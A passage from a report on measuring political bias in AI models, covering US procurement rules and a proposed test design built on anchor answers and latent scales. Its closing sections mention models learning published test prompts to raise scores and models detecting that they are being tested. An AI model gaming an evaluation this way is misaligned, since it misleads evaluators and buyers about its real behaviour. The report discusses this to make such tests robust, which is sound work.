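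That December, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a model or system card (a summary of how the model works and how it performed in tests), resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. For more sensitive uses, they can ask for more, including the results of bias evaluations, and OMB gives paired prompts on political topics as an example. OMB does not set a passing score. Unlike most critics, Hickok (2026) finds the guidance too lax, objecting that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies weak scrutiny to existing contracts.

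The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies use, then tried to write a standard clause. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), restored "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of dogma and left out the order's exception for judgements that the user prompts or can readily see. Under the draft, the government could test models with its own benchmarks and keep them secret, so a seller could fail a neutrality test without learning how the government had defined neutrality. The seller could also have to pay decommissioning costs if the government ended the contract because the model broke the principles.

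A revised draft in June partly fixed this. It would require GSA to reveal its benchmarks if it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against a contractor, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Companies were still unhappy. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a coalition of contractors who often supply models that other companies built, which wrote that such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

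GSA removed most of the disputed language from the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026.

| Text | DEI as an example of dogma | What sellers must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order, July 2025 | Yes | Comply with both principles, the second if necessary by disclosure |
| OMB guidance, December 2025 | No | Supply documents that let agencies judge compliance |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes | Make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles |
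| GSA clause, October 2026 | No | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |

The final clause no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. On request, contractors must also provide documents about how they test for the principles, although the clause no longer lists those principles.

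*'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports reactions to the change. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, does not object to testing for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for political abuse, though an administration with an agenda could still interpret "objectivity" broadly.

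The order's own principles remain in force. On 20 October, the day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon sent its buyers templates for applying those principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance is mandatory but buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. OMB's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

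Over fifteen months, officials who had to turn the order into enforceable contracts removed much of its specific language. The vaguer wording is easier for opponents to accept because it no longer singles out one side's ideas. But it also gives more discretion to whichever official runs the test, and a later administration with opposite views could use the same words against models it considers right-wing.

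### How sure is sure enough?

Evidence can show how likely a factual claim is to be true, but not how likely it must be before a model should state it plainly. As when an agency decides whether to buy a model, the threshold depends on what each mistake would cost. If p is the probability that the claim is true, a the cost of stating a false claim plainly and b the cost of presenting a true one as open, the model should speak plainly when

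p > a / (a + b)

Someone who considers the two mistakes equally bad will want the model to speak plainly once p exceeds 0.5, while someone who thinks wrongly treating a question as settled is nineteen times worse will want it to wait until p exceeds 0.95. If both estimate p at 0.9, they will disagree about what the model should do even though they agree about the evidence.

For the human role in global warming, p is so close to 1 that nearly any reasonable weighting gives the same result. The same may be true of an honest vote count after several recounts. Disputes over the weighting matter most for claims with good but incomplete evidence, such as the effect of executions on murder rates.

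Probabilities cannot settle moral questions such as whether the death penalty is just. Yet hardly anyone wants a balanced answer on whether slavery was wrong, so developers treat some moral questions, like some factual ones, as closed. They can defend this by pointing to near-universal agreement, but they are still relying on a shared moral judgement. Fewer people share that judgement about some other human rights, such as paid holidays, so whoever writes the rule has to choose which rights to treat as closed questions.

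## How could these methods be combined in one test of political bias?

A test could make its disputed choices visible by combining V-Dem's methods with the prompts and graders that AI companies already use. The design below is not an established test, and nobody appears to have run all its parts together.

1. The testers publish several definitions of bias before collecting any answers: perceived slant, unequal help for the two sides, low approval from either side, and missing viewpoints. They also list the questions on which they do not expect balance, with their reasons.
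2. They draw the issues by a published rule, such as every national ballot measure of the past five years. Chen and colleagues note that the questionnaires usually given to models have only 20 to 65 questions, and a rule like this can supply more. For each issue, the testers write a neutral request and one from each side, in several wordings.
3. They recruit coders from both sides and a third group who fit neither, and add models from several developers as graders.
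4. Every coder and grader rates the same ten anchor answers, which are fixed texts mixed in with the answers under test.
5. A statistical model like V-Dem's estimates where each answer lies, with separate thresholds for each group and for the coders within it.
6. The testers report the results under every definition, with intervals, by topic and by group.

### Writing and using the anchors

Anchor answers do the job of V-Dem's vignettes, and testers can reuse them for years to see whether coders' standards drift.

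An anchor answer meant to be balanced may still lean to one side. For *PoliticsBench* (2026), three models graded a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning answer and a balanced control on a scale where positive numbers mean left. The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5, and the three graders gave the control similar scores. Either the control leaned left or all three graders misplaced zero, and we can't tell which from their agreement. Testers should therefore estimate the anchors' relative positions from the ratings, and fix only one anchor at zero to give the scale an origin.

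The closest precedent for putting people and graders on one scale comes from research on hate speech. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a collection in which 70 reference comments have more than 200 human ratings each. They used the human ratings to fix the comments' positions on a scale, then estimated how strict nine language models were on that scale. All nine labelled comments hateful more readily than the median person.

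They also estimated whether each model's strictness changed with the group a comment targeted. Of the 126 adjustments they estimated, 82 were statistically significant, and every model more readily rated comments targeting Muslims as hateful than its general strictness predicted. In a political test, the same adjustment would show whether a grader is harder on conservative answers than on liberal ones.

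High agreement between graders did not guarantee that they used the scale sensibly. On the question about violence, the nine models agreed well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), but the estimated thresholds between the five answers were in the wrong order. Testers who find this problem can merge the categories that graders do not distinguish.

### An answer that leans left for some readers

Suppose an answer lies at −0.5 on a latent slant scale, where lower numbers are further left, and coders perceive it with errors of standard deviation 1. The boundary between "leans left" and "balanced" is at −0.8 for liberal coders and −0.2 for conservative ones. The formula in V-Dem's model then gives these probabilities of a rating of "balanced" or further right:

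| | Position | Liberal coders | Conservative coders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer under test | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Anchor answer | 0 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Without a statistical model, the result depends on which coders are recruited. About 57% of the panel will put the answer at "balanced" or further right if 80% of the coders are liberal, compared with about 43% if 80% are conservative.

The anchor ratings measure the difference between the two groups' thresholds. On a normal curve, the anchor's probabilities of 0.79 and 0.58 put it 0.8 and 0.2 standard deviations from the thresholds, a gap of 0.6. The tested answer's probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38 correspond to 0.3 and −0.3, which is also a gap of 0.6. Because the gap is the same for both texts, it counts in the model as a difference in thresholds, and the answer has a single position. If both groups had rated the anchor alike, the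 gap would have been specific to the tested answer.

The position of −0.5 means only that the answer is half a unit to the left of the anchor. Adding 0.5 to every position and threshold would not change any of the probabilities, so the model provides no evidence about whether the anchor is neutral.

### Is the gap a habit or the dispute itself?

The hardest question is how to interpret the gap of 0.6. It may only reflect a difference in how coders use the scale, like those V-Dem corrects, with conservative coders ticking "leans left" at a milder slant. Correcting for it would let testers compare a model rated by a mostly liberal panel this year with one rated by a mostly conservative panel next year. Testers who take this view would publish the position, −0.5, with its interval, and put the thresholds in a technical appendix.

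But the boundary in question is that of "balanced", and the two sides disagree about what counts as balanced. A conservative may think an answer unfair if it gives the case for stricter immigration rules a single sentence, while a liberal thinks one sentence is enough, and neither has misused the scale. If testers treated the gap as a habit, they would remove this political disagreement from the results and present what was left as a finding about bias. Testers who see the gap as political disagreement would publish both probabilities, 0.62 and 0.38. They would also report that answers between −0.8 and −0.2 are in dispute, because most conservatives would call them left-leaning and most liberals would not. The answer under test is exactly in the middle of that range.

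Some evidence could favour one reading over the other. The boundary between "balanced" and "leans right" matters, since the same gap on the left could belong to either of these patterns:

| Pattern | Liberals' "balanced" range | Conservatives' "balanced" range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservatives are stricter about slant in both directions | −0.8 to 0.8 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| The sides put the centre in different places | −0.8 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.8 |

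The first pattern looks like strictness. In the second, the liberals' centre is at −0.3 and the conservatives' is at 0.3, as a political disagreement would produce. Testers could also check whether the gap between the groups changes with the topic. A habit such as strictness should appear on every topic, even a planning dispute in a foreign town where neither side has a stake, while a political disagreement should be largest on the issues that divide the parties.

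Even the second pattern might come from perception, since partisans can notice and remember different parts of the same text. Asking coders to mark the sentences that support each side would help separate differences in perception from differences in standards. If both groups mark the same sentences and still disagree about balance, they are applying different standards.

The correction is most defensible for tracking models over time and least defensible for judging whether an answer is biased. The same fitted model gives the position and both sets of thresholds, so testers can publish all of them, but if they reduce the results to a single headline number, they will favour one interpretation.

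### Latent scales for models' own positions

Researchers have already fitted similar statistical models to language models' political answers. These studies mostly estimate which positions a language model takes, whereas the design above estimates how readers judge its text.

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, first measured whether a model takes a position at all, then whether that position leans left or right. They gave 105 statements to GPT-3.5, a small Llama model, and versions of each that they had trained to be liberal or conservative. The original GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position 93% of the time and the original Llama 55%, compared with less than 2% for the two partisan versions of GPT-3.5. Wachter and colleagues conclude that standard models avoid politics more than they take sides.

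Measuring avoidance separately from slant is worth copying. The scale is less reliable, because its endpoints depend on how the researchers trained the partisan versions. The 630 answers to each statement also came from only six models answering 105 times each, so they provide much less information about the statement than answers from 630 different respondents would.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 43 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and voters. It avoids the term "political bias" because the term presupposes a definition of neutrality. The models voted on 1,221 bills that Congress had voted on, decided 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and answered 46 questions from a survey of 60,000 voters. The court comparison used an item response model that fixed the conservative justice Antonin Scalia towards one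 end of the scale and the liberal justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg towards the other.

The models looked fairly moderate next to members of Congress, but every model was on the Democratic side of the scale for voters, and some were further left than the average strong Democrat. The order of the models also differed between the two scales. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the bills and among the most liberal on the voter survey, while Phi 3.5 MoE moved in the opposite direction. Researchers who use a latent scale therefore still have to choose a comparison group.

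The models' overall positions also did not show their strong positions on particular issues. About half of their positions on individual issues were to the left of the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican's.

Another approach begins with a theory of what left and right mean. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, took statements from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, and labelled each as left or right and as economic or cultural. For each side's statements, they subtracted the share a model disagreed with from the share it agreed with, then calculated

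bias = ½ × (net agreement with the right − net agreement with the left)

The result runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees equally with both sides scores zero, so the formula measures a consistent lean.

Faulborn and colleagues gave 11 models, now old, 30 versions of each statement in their questionnaire and in the Political Compass. None of the models was clearly on the right. The two questionnaires ranked the models similarly, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.60 on cultural issues and 0.71 on economic ones. If there were no ties, the questionnaires ordered 11 of the 55 pairs of models differently on cultural issues and 8 on economic ones.

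### Running the test many ways

Any version of the test reflects choices that other competent testers would make differently. A multiverse analysis repeats a study under many defensible combinations of choices. A specification curve sorts the results from lowest to highest, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on those choices.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on one analytical choice. AI agents analysed the same data on immigration and welfare in 4,392 ways that passed a methodological review. Measuring immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country cut the odds of a positive conclusion to about a ninth, while measuring it by new arrivals raised them about fivefold. Results can also be less sensitive to such choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reran a study that relied on automatic text classification, and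 the effects mostly kept the same direction. The choice of classifier mattered more than the other choices, and some combinations of choices produced no result.

Tests of language models have too many possible versions to run them all. The Political Compass study in *Navigating the digital spectrum* had 134,400 possible combinations of settings for each political role it gave a model. It used Latin hypercube sampling to choose 300 combinations spread evenly over the options for each setting, so each language appeared about 21 times and each answer format about 75 times. That is enough to estimate the average score and the effect of each setting, but not how every setting interacts with the others.

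Some choices deserve a place in every such analysis:

- Wording matters more than repetition. In *Clash of Languages*, differences between prompts still caused most of the variation when the researchers set the models' randomness to zero.
- The type of task can change the result. For the nine models that Barmettler tested both ways, a model's position on a questionnaire did not predict the direction of its votes in referendums.
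- The user's apparent politics matter. Törnberg and Schimmel found that introducing the user as a conservative Republican moved models' answers about eight times as far as introducing them as a progressive Democrat.
- Instructions can move a model too. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) recommends reporting how far they do so alongside the model's position.
- Language and translation are hard to separate. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used the Political Compass's official versions, but its main comparison could not show whether a difference came from the model or the translation.

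Testers could then report, for example, that model A was further left than model B in 83% of the versions. This percentage depends on which versions the testers included, since ten nearly identical versions would count ten times, so it is not the probability that A is further left.

### How many coders, and at what cost?

The number of coders needed depends on whether the testers want to estimate thresholds, a single answer or a whole model. In the example, if n liberal and n conservative coders rate one anchor, the standard error of the estimated gap between their thresholds is about √(3.6/n). With 20 coders on each side, the 95% interval around the gap of 0.6 is about ±0.83, so the testers could not tell whether a gap exists. With 200 on each side, it is about ±0.26. Having 20 coders on each side rate ten anchors also produces 200 ratings per side, but this is a weaker substitute for 200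 coders per side if coders on the same side differ a lot.

Testers who care mainly about averages need fewer ratings per answer. Even with known thresholds, ten ratings place an answer like the one in the example only to within about ±0.8, but over 300 such answers, the rating error in a model's average shrinks to about ±0.05. An error in the thresholds does not shrink, because it shifts every answer the same way, so it makes sense to collect many ratings of the anchors and few of everything else. The hate speech collection has a similar imbalance, with at least four ratings for each of the 5,990 ordinary comments that Sachdeva and Boudol used.

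Suppose the testers collect 300 answers from each of six models and want ten human ratings of each answer. They would need 600 coders, each rating 30 answers and the ten anchors, for a total of 24,000 ratings. At two minutes a rating and $15 an hour, the coders would cost roughly $12,000 before recruitment fees. Each extra language would add to the cost. Wachter and colleagues, who used no human coders, spent less than $10 on access to OpenAI's models and about 40 hours of processor time. Automated graders could rate most of the ordinary answers, provided that people still rated the anchors and a fresh sample each round.

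### Training to the test

If a test affects sales, developers have a reason to train their models for it. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* already treats political consistency as a training target. Such training could teach a model to treat both sides fairly, but the model might instead learn the test's prompts or phrasing that the grader scores highly, which would raise its score without making its ordinary answers fairer.

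Using several definitions of bias makes some ways of gaming the test less effective. A model that hedges every answer may look less slanted, but it will probably lose approval and give both sides less help. Keeping the test secret would make it harder to game, but would also hide how the testers define bias. As a compromise, the testers could publish the definitions, sampling rule and code in advance, then draw new issues and write new prompts for each round and release them afterwards. They could also retire and publish a few anchors each round, keeping the rest to link one round's scale to the next.

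Comparing a model's scores on old and new prompts would help to show whether it has learned the published ones. Suppose a model scores −0.1 on last year's published prompts and −0.5 on this year's. The new issues might be harder, so the testers should also run a model released before last year's prompts became public. If that older model scores about the same on both sets, the newer one has probably learned the old prompts.

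Models may also detect that they are being tested. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the person behind a survey question, 94% of 353 responses described a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. Requests taken from real conversations, with the users' permission, would be harder to tell apart from everyday use.
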